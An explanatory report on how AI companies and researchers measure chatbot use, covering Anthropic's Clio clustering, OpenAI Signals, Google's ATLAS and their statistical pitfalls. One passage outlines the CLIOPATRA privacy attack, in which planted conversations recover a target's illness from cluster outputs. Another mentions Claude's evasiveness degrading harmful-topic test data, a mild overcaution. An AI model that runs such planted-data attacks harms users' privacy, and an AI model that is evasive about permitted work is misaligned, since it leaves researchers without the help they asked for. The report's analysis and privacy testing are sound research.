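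Rawlings gathered about 1.2 million reviews, written over 16 months, of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. He tagged some by hand, developed seven categories, tested a prompt on a few hundred reviews and then had ChatGPT label the rest. About 415,000 reviews fitted a category. He explains the drop by saying that one review could fall into several categories, but that would add labels without lowering the number of reviews. A likelier reason is that many reviews don't mention a use. He gives no error rate for ChatGPT's labels.

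Across all seven apps, entertainment and companionship ranked highest. When Rawlings removed Character.AI and Replika, looking things up and learning took the top two places, followed by productivity, companionship and entertainment. The order for "AI" as a whole therefore depends on which apps someone includes and how many reviews each one gets. The change in ranking is strong evidence that companionship is concentrated in apps built for it. But companionship still ranked fairly high in the other five apps, and his category for it includes advice as well as empathy and social connection.

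Rawlings thinks app reviews are more candid than forum posts because people write them for the developer and have less reason to perform for a crowd. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew the older GPT-4o, Reddit and Twitter users protested loudly, but he found no similar outcry in the reviews. A topic that dominates a forum may matter much less to users elsewhere.

Reviews also have selection problems. People often write them to praise an app or complain about it, so reviews can overrepresent features in the news relative to everyday use. In spring 2025, reviews about entertainment surged when ChatGPT users turned photos into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and people left bad reviews for Grok and Gemini because those apps couldn't do the same. App store reviews probably also miss much of the work people do with AI on a computer. Rawlings concludes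 that "most people" use general assistants for answers, learning and work, but reviews don't show this, and forum posts wouldn't either.

### What anecdotes are good for

A single genuine post proves that a use exists, though counting posts is a poor way to measure how common that use is. In one post from the 2025 list, someone who had stopped in a bus lane asked ChatGPT to write an appeal, and the council cancelled the penalty. A chat log would not usually include that outcome because it came after the chat ended.

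Posts can reveal new uses before anyone has added them to a survey or classifier. They can also show what people want to do but can't yet. One person in the 2025 material wanted an AI that would cancel a subscription before the company started charging, a task suited to the AI agents that have since become common. Posts may also reveal rare but serious harms. Zao-Sanders points to people on Reddit and similar sites who described intense experiences of "AI psychosis", delusions linked to chatbot use. Such cases could be too few to notice in a percentage of messages, but they still deserve investigation.

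Posts can also explain why people use AI. A South African in the 2025 list wrote that they turned to AI because their country has one psychologist for every 100,000 people, and that data safety stops being a concern when your health is getting worse. Someone in the 2024 list described therapists who weren't taking patients or didn't accept the writer's insurance. Both accounts suggest that some people use AI because they can't get human help, which a log entry labelled "emotional support" wouldn't show.

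Researchers can study these reasons without claiming to know how common they are. Santa Clara University's *Can AI Really Care?* describes how the psychologist Luo and the computer scientist Smita Ghosh looked for recurring themes in Reddit posts about ChatGPT and therapy. Luo found that people sometimes idealise ChatGPT as combining the best of a therapist with the best of a machine.

Surveys can collect similar stories from people who would never post them. In the survey for Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), people who said they told AI things they wouldn't tell other people could describe the experience in their own words. One wrote about worries over relationships and family, and said it was easier to ask questions without feeling judged. Some people will skip the written answer, but the survey also records how many said they did this, so researchers can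 tell how common it is among respondents as well as why it happens.

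## How Anthropic groups conversations without people reading them

Chat logs include the routine requests that few people post about. They also contain private details, and there are too many logs for staff to read, so Anthropic has Claude read them instead. Its system, Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), sorts conversations into clusters and reports each cluster's size with a short description. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system works and estimates that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

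People do read a few conversations. A small number of authorised staff can open conversations to enforce Anthropic's rules, and reviewers read 200 to test Clio. But people who use Clio for research see only the clusters.

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Priya, a nurse in Leeds, asks Claude to help her write to her landlord about mould in her bathroom. After several drafts, she mentions that the dispute is keeping her awake and asks how to calm down at night. Claude sends twelve replies, ten about the letter and two about sleep.

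Clio starts with a random sample, drawn in one of two ways. If it samples conversations, it is as likely to pick Priya's as one with a single reply. If it samples Claude's replies and then looks up the conversations they came from, it is up to twelve times as likely to pick hers, which gives long conversations more weight. The second method also cuts off each conversation after the last reply sampled from it. If the last reply sampled from Priya's conversation was the sixth, the data leaves out her sleep problem. For their main list of uses, Tamkin and colleagues used the first method to sample 1 million conversations from eight days in October 2024. By June 2026, Anthropic was sampling some conversations every day for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work.

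Claude then answers questions about each conversation, which Anthropic calls "facets". Some have fixed answers, such as a rating from 1 to 5, and Clio counts these. Others are open, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Claude has to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For Priya, it might write "to draft a letter asking a landlord to repair mould". This leaves out her name and Leeds, and also her insomnia, because the answer covers only her overall request.

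A second model turns each summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that works like a position on a map. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions even if they share few words. Priya's summary would be near "to write a complaint to a letting agent about a broken boiler" and far from "to fix an error in a Python script".

Clio groups these vectors with a standard algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, which can be in the thousands. The algorithm picks k starting points as centres, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its summaries. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the summaries and their centres, Σ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖², where xᵢ is the vector for summary i and mᵢ is the centre of its cluster.

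The algorithm puts every summary in a cluster, even one that falls halfway between letters about repairs and questions about tenants' rights. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum without natural gaps, so the boundaries depend partly on k, the number of clusters. As with Zao-Sanders's rankings, a use can look big or small depending on how finely someone divides the data. Anthropic doesn't publish its exact values of k, because spammers could use them to work out how much they can generate before they show up as a cluster.

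Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, so that a description can't be about one person. In the 2024 version, Claude read 50 random summaries from each remaining cluster and 50 from just outside it, then wrote a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words. Priya's cluster might be called "Write letters to landlords about repairs".

Thousands of clusters are still too many to look through, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes batches of about 40 similar clusters, proposes broader categories, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. It repeats this until only a few categories remain at the top. Priya's cluster might go under "Help with housing problems" and then "Give legal and financial guidance", or it might go under "Write letters and emails". Claude has to choose one, and its choice determines which top-level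 category includes every conversation in the cluster.

Finally, Claude checks the cluster descriptions for private information and removes any that contain it. It scores them from 1, for details that could identify one person, to 5, for nothing identifying. A score of 3 is acceptable and means the details could narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts and 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2, but no cluster description scored below 4. Claude also assigned these scores, though it had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

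The results count Priya's conversation among those about letters to landlords. The method's main advantage is that Clio can find uses nobody has thought of beforehand. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that web and mobile app development made up over 10% of conversations, but it also lists clusters about crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry".

### How well Clio sorts topics

Nobody knows the true mix of topics in real conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on invented ones. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide these into narrower topics and write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without knowing the categories. Claude then matched each cluster to one of the 20 categories. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random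 guessing. Accuracy ranged from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which may also have lowered the quality of the invented conversations.

These tests were easier than the real task. Claude wrote each test conversation about one narrow topic, while real conversations can change topic, as Priya's did. Clio also had the correct list of categories for the final step. When it had to create its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered troubleshooting technology.

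The team also checked the steps by hand on real data. Reviewers judged 96% of Claude's summaries of 200 conversations accurate. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged half of those conversations. For the 100 ordinary ones, reviewers judged 93% of the summaries accurate, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The main problem was that Claude left out some requests when it summarized long conversations on several topics. Reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

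If these two kinds of error are independent, about 90% of ordinary conversations (0.93 × 0.97) get both an accurate summary and a suitable cluster. That is accurate enough to show that coding is much more common than crosswords, but not to show which of two similar-sized clusters is really larger.

These figures are all for topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them to support clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the 2024 team didn't validate. It is much easier to tell that Priya wants a letter than how anxious she is or whether Claude agreed with her too quickly.

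In its one check that went beyond topics, the 2024 team had Claude and the reviewers each rate how concerning the same 200 conversations were, from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.84, which means they put the conversations in much the same order. But rank correlation doesn't measure whether the scores themselves matched. It could have been perfect even if Claude had rated every conversation as more concerning than the reviewers did.

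### Where clusters mislead

The appendix, published in August 2026, includes Anthropic's guidance to help outside researchers interpret clusters. One problem is that Claude answers every question, even when the conversation contains no relevant information. In Anthropic's example, a researcher asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude might infer that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, if a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, every conversation will end up in a cluster about a fault. Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first.

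Cluster names also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse, and its prompts tell Claude to describe harm clearly and slightly favour names that do so. Claude's tendency to mention even minor problems adds to this. It could label ordinary help with Priya's rights as a tenant "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with her "uncritical sycophancy". The name then applies to the whole cluster, including the roughly 3% of conversations that don't fit, and may describe the most worrying conversations better than the typical ones.

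Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, partly because Claude words its summaries differently each time. One run might group all letters to landlords together, while another separates letters about repairs from letters about deposits. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so one cluster can contain several unrelated activities. One cluster may therefore be larger than another only because of how that run grouped the conversations.

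Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, but Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Priya's conversation would be missing from a cluster about sleep or stress. If people often bring up their feelings in the middle of a practical task, the clusters will make emotional use look rarer than it is.

Because of these errors, Anthropic strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. Rare harms are the easiest to overstate. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 conversations contain harmful legal advice. Claude correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, for a total of 288. The harm then seems to occur in 2.9% of conversations instead of 1%, and over two-thirds of the flagged conversations contain no harmful legal advice.

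Clusters can also make a harm look rarer than it is. Clio leaves out groups below the minimum size, and it may miss misuse that someone has split into several innocent-looking requests. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a behaviour doesn't occur.

Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters only to look more closely at what each category contains. Very small rates are uncertain with either method. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes using the same tool to analyze 250,000 conversations, of which about 0.002%, or about five at most, broke the company's election rules. False alarms must have been very rare, because wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 10,000 would have produced a rate five times as high. But we can't tell from the 0.002% how many violations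 the tool missed, and with so few cases, chance alone could have halved or doubled the rate.

### Outside researchers put their own questions

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with three outside groups that wanted to ask their own questions about Claude's users: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that it believes the groups' studies are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

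Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The samples included Free, Pro and Max accounts but no business customers. The Claude Code sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them and sent back cluster descriptions and counts.

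Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information and information that could help people break its rules. The groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. But their independence was limited, because Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the runs, helped adapt the research questions to what the tool could handle and had the final say over which data to share.

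Anthropic redacted or removed 1.9% of the clusters for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. These clusters accounted for between 3% and 4.3% of conversations. Anthropic says it shared most clusters about misuse but withheld those that explained how people had got around its safeguards. It also removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the clusters misleading. The 3.3% doesn't include those results.

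A poorly worded question is hard to detect when nobody can compare the answers with the conversations. Anthropic's own researchers spend weeks rewording a question and rerunning it. The outside groups couldn't do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, before a single full run on Claude data. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude data, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories for Claude's users.

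Oxford's early results rely on the kind of judgement that the 2024 tests didn't cover. When Claude was warm, users tended to be more positive, and when it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back. This pattern is plausible, but Claude rated both sides. If it rated both sides generously whenever a conversation seemed friendly overall, the ratings would be correlated even if neither side's behaviour affected the other's.

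METR checked Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would have taken without AI by comparing them with known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, which supports using the estimates to compare tasks. But the correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low on average, which matters for any claim about the number of hours saved.

### Over half of which conversations?

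Anthropic's announcement says the Stanford study found that "over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks to AI". *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower finding. In the study, Claude sorted 249,834 conversations into four levels of importance, with a fifth option for those that had no task with clear stakes.

| Level | Definition | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
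|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private, fully reversible and minor | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | Moderate stakes, mostly within a team | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo or has high internal impact | 44% | 29% |
| High-stakes | Irreversible, or has major public, financial or legal impact | 12% | 8% |
| No task with clear stakes | Casual chat, open-ended exploration or simple questions | – | 34% |

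The top two levels make up 56% of the conversations with a task, but only about 37% of all conversations. There is a similar mistake in the paper's abstract, which gives the share of conversations in which Claude actively teaches as 67%. That figure excludes the 30% of conversations in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. With those included, the share is 47%.

The result also depends heavily on the wording of the question. A task has to meet only one of the conditions to count as consequential, and the instructions to Claude list "client email requiring careful wording" as an example. Priya's letter would probably qualify because it goes to her landlord. If a consequential task had to be both hard to undo and damaging to get wrong, many letters and emails would drop to a lower level. The instructions also include a reminder to note whether high impact pushes an internal task up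 to "consequential", but no reminder to consider moving a task down.

The word "delegating" overstates the evidence. Claude rated how important the task was, not how much of it the user handed over, so correcting the commas in a contract could count as high-stakes. In the same study, Claude judged that the user led the work in 72% of conversations.

Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. At first, Claude's labels matched their own 56% of the time. They revised the instructions until every label matched, but they used the same ten conversations throughout, so we don't know how well the final instructions work on others. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be weak evidence, since a classifier that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

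The share of high-stakes tasks in the table almost exactly matches the 7.8% of all conversations found with a separate yes-or-no question, though the two questions used nearly the same definition. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were almost twice as long as those about ephemeral ones, at 12.4 turns against 6.5. Counting turns doesn't require judgement, so this suggests that the levels reflect a real difference.

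Comparisons between topics depend less on the exact cutoff, because Claude applied the same definitions to all of them. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average level and schoolwork the lowest, but the definition of "high-stakes" mentions legal and financial impact, so it partly determines that ranking. The study supports the claim that over a third of conversations involve work that matters to someone else or would be hard to undo, using a broad definition that includes many ordinary emails.

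### The privacy test

Before publishing the pilot's clusters, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with a document that set out the privacy risks it wanted to prevent. The researchers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more on request, to try to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone or find any breach of the privacy standard in the document. However, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description contained phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and make descriptions less likely to copy distinctive wording.

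The test was based on an attacker who has only what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic also considered an attacker who plants conversations in the data to expose another user, but judged this far too difficult to be worthwhile. The planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and then pass automated and human review, and Anthropic reveals the sampling dates only after a study.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tried this kind of attack on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations. They assumed the attacker already knew a few facts about the target. In samples of about 1,000 conversations, they could confidently recover the target's illness in up to 65% of cases, depending on which AI models ran the system. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, the figure fell to 2%, but the answers the attack did produce were still correct.

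Annamalai and colleagues argue that Imperial's test doesn't rule out such an attack, because outside researchers or people they know could learn a study's design in advance. They are right that the test didn't cover this, but their own experiments always included the target's conversation in the sample, which a real attacker couldn't arrange. The risk to any one user is therefore probably much lower than even the 2% suggests. Larger minimum cluster sizes should reduce the risk further but will also hide more of the rare uses Clio could otherwise find.

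## How OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sort messages into categories

OpenAI wrote its list of categories first and has a model choose one label for each message, whereas Anthropic derives its clusters from the conversations. A fixed list can't reveal a use nobody thought of, but it lets researchers follow the same category from month to month. Chatterji and colleagues used this method in *How People Use ChatGPT*, the September 2025 study behind the 1.9% figure, and OpenAI has since turned it into a regular data series called OpenAI Signals. Google combines fixed labels with clusters, and Microsoft has matched conversations to a list of work activities.

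### From a message to a label

If Priya had written to ChatGPT about her mould instead of to Claude, her message might have been included in OpenAI's 2025 study, which covered messages that adults on the Free, Plus and Pro plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI's system drew conversations at random, then picked one message at random from each.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes what happens to a sampled message. An automated tool removes personal details, and the system cuts the link between the message and the account. A model then reads the message and up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, each cut off at 5,000 characters, and assigns the message a label. No researcher sees the text. The model needs the earlier messages because many prompts, such as "make it shorter", mean little on their own. It receives no information about the user's job or education.

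If Priya sent ten messages about the letter and two about sleep, the system has a one-in-six chance of picking one about sleep. Over thousands of similar conversations, about a sixth of the sampled messages would be about sleep, which matches their actual share, whereas Anthropic's clusters would leave all of them out.

OpenAI publishes the full instructions it gives the model. In the work prompt, OpenAI asks whether the message seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment". Its two examples are rewriting an HR complaint, which counts as work, and asking whether ice reduces pimples, which doesn't. The prompt doesn't mention homework, job applications, volunteering or learning to code in the hope of a better job, so the model has to classify these without specific instructions. Priya's letter would count as personal, but a letting agent could send ChatGPT almost the same request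 for work.

The topic prompt lists 24 labels, and the model must choose exactly one. OpenAI then combines the labels into seven topics: writing, practical guidance, seeking information, technical help, multimedia, self-expression, and other or unknown. OpenAI's own examples place some similar requests in different topics. "How do black holes work?" counts as practical guidance because it is tutoring, while "What is regenerative agriculture?" counts as seeking information. Changing a flat tyre is also practical guidance, but cooking salmon is seeking information. Multimedia covers pictures and videos, but also requests for slides for a tax law conference or a spreadsheet of mortgage payments, so a rise in multimedia may partly reflect office documents.

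The published prompts let anyone apply OpenAI's definitions to other data. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), for example, uses the work prompt on Australian messages from WildChat.

### How often people and models agree

To test a classifier, researchers compare its labels with those of people who read the same messages. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, since two people who labelled at random would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

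κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of messages on which the two sets of labels agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person and a model each label 30% of messages as work, and their labels match for 88% of messages. By chance they would match for 58% (0.3² + 0.7²), so kappa is (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.71. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be only 33%, and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

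OpenAI couldn't have people read ChatGPT users' messages, so it tested its classifiers on WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their chats. The blog Thoughtful Technologist points out that the test used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 for topics and 0.13 for interaction quality, a judgement of how satisfied the user seemed. A kappa of 0.46 means that two people chose the same topic for between 50% and 60% of messages, depending on how many labels they had and how common each one was. When people disagree this much, there is no clear right answer for a model to match. The satisfaction labels are barely better than guesses, and small differences between topics are not very reliable.

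OpenAI's system samples a message, cuts the conversation off there, and asks the model to label that last message. The blog also objects that a work conversation ending with "thanks" would count as personal, and the model made this mistake in the blog's test with an invented conversation. But a "thanks" at the end of a long exchange can cause a wrong label only for that message.

The difference between work and personal use seems easier to judge than the topic. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), an independent study of ChatGPT histories that users donated, added coursework as a third category. One author labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's labels. The author and the model agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. About two-thirds of the disagreements (15 of 194 conversations) were personal conversations that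 the model labelled as work, often because the user wrote in a businesslike style. If OpenAI's classifier makes the same mistake, its figures for work are somewhat too high.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between its classifier and the consensus of two human reviewers. It attributes the remaining disagreements to ambiguous conversations, not systematic error. The high kappa doesn't establish this, because a classifier could consistently make the same kind of mistake and still agree with people on most conversations. The 15 personal conversations it labelled as work are an example of this kind of mistake.

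Finer categories are harder to assign. In Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025), three people judged which work activities matched what a user was trying to do and, separately, what the AI did. Someone who asks how to fix a printer is trying to repair equipment, while the AI is giving advice. On a test set of 100, agreement between pairs of people (kappa) ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 for the user's goal and from 0.49 to 0.57 for the AI's action. Agreement between the classifying model and each person ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 for the goal and from 0.34 to 0.53 for the action. People agreed with each other only moderately, and the model usually agreed with them a little less.

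### Two years of ChatGPT messages

The current release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, came out on 26 October 2026. It covers July 2024 to September 2026 and samples a million messages from each month, ten times as many as the first release in February. It uses the same prompts as the 2025 study. Luís Rijo, who runs the marketing news site PPC Land, went through all 24 data files and reports these shares of messages in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). The last row of topics is the remainder after subtracting the others.

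| | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help (programming, maths and data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Seeking information, self-expression and other | 24.3% | 37.1% |
| *Work-related, across all topics* | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025, mainly because writing fell. Practical guidance gained only 2 points, while the topics in the last row together gained almost 13.

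Chance can't explain changes this large, because with a million messages the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI also adds random noise to the published figures so that nobody can use them to learn about a particular message. The formula in the first release implies that this noise adds a typical error of two or three messages in 100,000 to worldwide shares. It matters more for small groups, such as one topic in one US state.

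Classifier mistakes are a more serious possibility, and Thoughtful Technologist suggests they might explain the growth of personal use. But constant error rates make a trend look smaller. For example, if a classifier recognises 90% of work messages and wrongly labels 5% of personal messages as work, a fall in the true share of work from 50% to 30% would be measured as a fall from 47.5% to 30.5%, which is 17 points instead of 20. Classifier mistakes could create a trend where none exists only if the error rates changed, for example if people began to give fewer clues that they were at work.

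Work and coding make up smaller shares of ChatGPT messages than two years ago, which Rijo summarises as people using ChatGPT less for both. But the number of these messages almost certainly rose. Chatterji and colleagues found that work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages 8-fold in the year to June 2025, so the total grew almost sixfold. Technical help fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of messages, but the number of technical messages would not have fallen if the total at least tripled. For the number to have fallen, ChatGPT would have had to lose about half of its message volume since mid-2025.

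The shift towards personal use happened mainly because people found more personal uses for ChatGPT as they kept using it. According to the 2025 study, more than two-thirds of the growth in personal messages came from changes within groups of people who had joined at the same time. The user base has also changed. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of messages from adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%. Over the same period, among users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share of messages from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%.

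### Did coding decline or move elsewhere?

Signals leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A programmer who used to paste error messages into ChatGPT and now gives the whole job to Codex disappears from the data, even if they get more help from AI than before. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is probably moving technical work to coding agents.

However, the timing doesn't fit Codex as the main cause. The 2025 study found that technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages in July 2024 to about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI didn't launch the Codex agent until May 2025, so most of the fall happened before many people could have switched to it.

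Codex also seems too small to explain the drop. In the September 2026 data, 4.6% of messages are technical. To bring the share back to 13.5%, the data would have to be missing about 10 technical messages for every 100 it includes. At the July 2025 rate of 18 billion messages a week, that would be about 1.9 billion a week. The Next Web reports that Codex had five million weekly users, about a fifth of them not developers. They would have to average more than 50 messages a day each, or more than 25 if there were twice as many of them.

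That calculation assumes that one message to Codex replaces one message to ChatGPT. But a single instruction to an agent may replace 20 ChatGPT messages spent pasting code back and forth. In that case, adding Codex to Signals would restore little of the lost share, even if people got just as much programming done. Once agents do much of the work, the share of messages is a poor measure of how much people rely on AI for coding.

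Programmers could also use tools that Signals doesn't cover, namely rival products and software that uses OpenAI's models behind the scenes. Programming made up 36% of Anthropic's sample, so some of the coding missing from ChatGPT may well be happening in Anthropic's products. The fall in technical help shows that coding has become a smaller share of what people do with ChatGPT's individual plans, but not that people use AI less for coding.

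The same problem affects the share of messages about work. Signals leaves out accounts that organisations manage, so when an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, work they used to do on personal accounts can drop out of the data and lower the measured share, even though the work continues.

Signals also omits deleted conversations. Like the 2025 study, it excludes minors, deleted or banned accounts, and everyone who opted out of training. It therefore misses most pupils' schoolwork, though it still includes minors who claim to be adults. OpenAI describes the age rule in two ways, one requiring a declared age of at least 18 and the other excluding only people who say they are younger, so it isn't clear whether accounts with no stated age are included.

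### Why OpenAI's two sets of figures differ

The 2025 study and Signals use the same prompts on the same product, but their figures for the same period don't always match. Work made up 47% of messages in June 2024 in the study and 51.6% in July 2024 in Signals, although the share was falling at the time. For July 2024, technical help was nearly 12% in the study and 13.5% in Signals. Writing was about 34% in both.

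OpenAI says this is because it changed how it samples messages. The study took one message from each conversation, while Signals samples evenly from all messages, so uses that involve long conversations have larger shares in Signals.

The explanation is plausible. If it accounts for the whole gap in work's share, conversations about work were about 20% longer than others, since 47 × 1.2 out of (47 × 1.2 + 53) is 51.6%. In Google's data, which comes from a different product, work conversations also have more back-and-forth than others in every region and income group. A change of sample may be a second cause. OpenAI must have drawn a new sample for v3.0 to get a million messages for July 2024, and people who had deleted their accounts or opted out of training since the earlier sample are probably missing from past months too.

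The study's figures, including the 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection, are therefore closer to shares of conversations, though almost everyone calls them shares of messages.

Mixing the two series can also produce a false trend. The share of work appears to recover from 27% in the study in June 2025 to 32.2% in Signals in September 2026. But if work conversations were still 20% longer, the study's 27% would correspond to about 31% in Signals. On that rough conversion, most of the fall in the share of work happened before mid-2025, and the share has changed little since.

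A third set of OpenAI figures, from its June 2026 release, uses a different list, which sorts messages into 53 "capabilities." OpenAI reported that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many capabilities as they had in their first 28 days. That count is cumulative, so it can't fall. Someone who tried image generation once in the second month and never again still counts as having broadened their use in the sixth.

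### Google's ATLAS

Google published its first large usage study, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026. The study analysed 14.65 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. These came from the Gemini app, AI Mode (a conversational form of Google Search) and the unpaid version of the Gemini API, which developers use to build Gemini into their own software.

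After filters remove personal details, a classifier labels each interaction as work or not. Gemini summarises the interactions, and an algorithm groups similar summaries into clusters, much as Anthropic's system does. Google discards any cluster with fewer than ten users. It then matches the remaining clusters to official lists, using O*NET's occupations and tasks for work and the American Time Use Survey's activities for everything else. Iscenko and colleagues say that their classifiers did at least as well as human experts in their tests, but that the most detailed categories are less reliable than the broad ones.

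About 14% of use in the app and AI Mode was for work, compared with 98.8% on the API. The study misses much of what people do with Google's AI at work because it leaves out paid API use, business subscriptions, and Gemini in Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs.

The app has over 900 million monthly users and AI Mode has over 1 billion. Iscenko and colleagues apply the 14% to these numbers and estimate that between 135 million and 260 million people use the products for work. But the 14% is a share of use, not of users, so the true number could be several times higher or much lower.

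The study's main finding about work is that AI use is broad but shallow. Google found use in 68% of occupations, which together employ 88% of American workers. In the median occupation with any use, it found use for 21% of the tasks. A task counts if at least 25 people anywhere in the world used Gemini for it in the sample, so an occupation can reach 21% even if most people in it never use AI, and a larger sample would raise the figure. Axios' *Google* (2026), a news report on the study, is therefore wrong to say that the average worker uses AI for only 21% of tasks, and the study itself has a similar sentence. The 88% likewise counts everyone employed in occupations where Google found use, whether or not they use Gemini themselves.

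People tried to have Gemini do a whole task in less than 10% of their use for non-routine cognitive work, such as design or hypothesis testing. They more often asked for partial drafts, improvements, ideas or information. Iscenko and colleagues describe the classifier they used to measure this as an initial attempt. The data also excludes Google's coding agent, where people are most likely to hand over whole tasks.

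Outside work, people ask Gemini about activities that fill 98% of Americans' waking hours. Government services and civic duties came up almost twenty times as often as the time people spend on them would suggest. The ratio is so high partly because people spend very little time on them, so these topics can still be a small share of all conversations. Iscenko and colleagues also estimate that AI's help at home could be worth about $100 billion a year in the US, but they assumed that it saves each person 30 minutes a week and didn't measure the time saved.

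### What can be compared across companies

| Figures | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signals topics in July 2024 and September 2026 | Yes | Both use the same prompts and sampling method and cover only individual plans |
| Work share in the 2025 ChatGPT study and in Signals | Roughly | The study weights conversations equally, and Signals weights messages equally |
| Work share on ChatGPT (32.2%) and on Gemini and AI Mode (about 14%) | Only as a hint | The units, prompts and months differ |
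| ChatGPT topics and Google's household activities | No | OpenAI's list describes the kind of help, and Google's describes the part of life it concerns |
| Share of occupations that use AI, according to Google and Anthropic | No | The companies use different samples and different privacy thresholds |
| Work activities in *Working with AI* and in Signals | Only the broad pattern | Both use O*NET's list, but Microsoft judges each possible match separately, while OpenAI picks one activity |

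OpenAI and Google seem to be measuring the same thing when they report the share of use that is for work, but part of the gap between their figures probably comes from different units. OpenAI counts messages rather than conversations, and work conversations are longer. But work conversations would have to be almost three times as long as the rest to turn 14% of conversations into 32% of messages, and the difference between OpenAI's own two series suggests a figure nearer 20%. AI Mode doesn't explain the gap, because Google reports 87% non-work use for both the app and AI Mode. The remaining explanations are that people use the two products for different things, or that the two classifiers treat doubtful cases differently. Running both prompts on the same conversations would show how much of the gap comes from the classifiers, but nobody has published such a test.

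## Conversations collected by outside researchers

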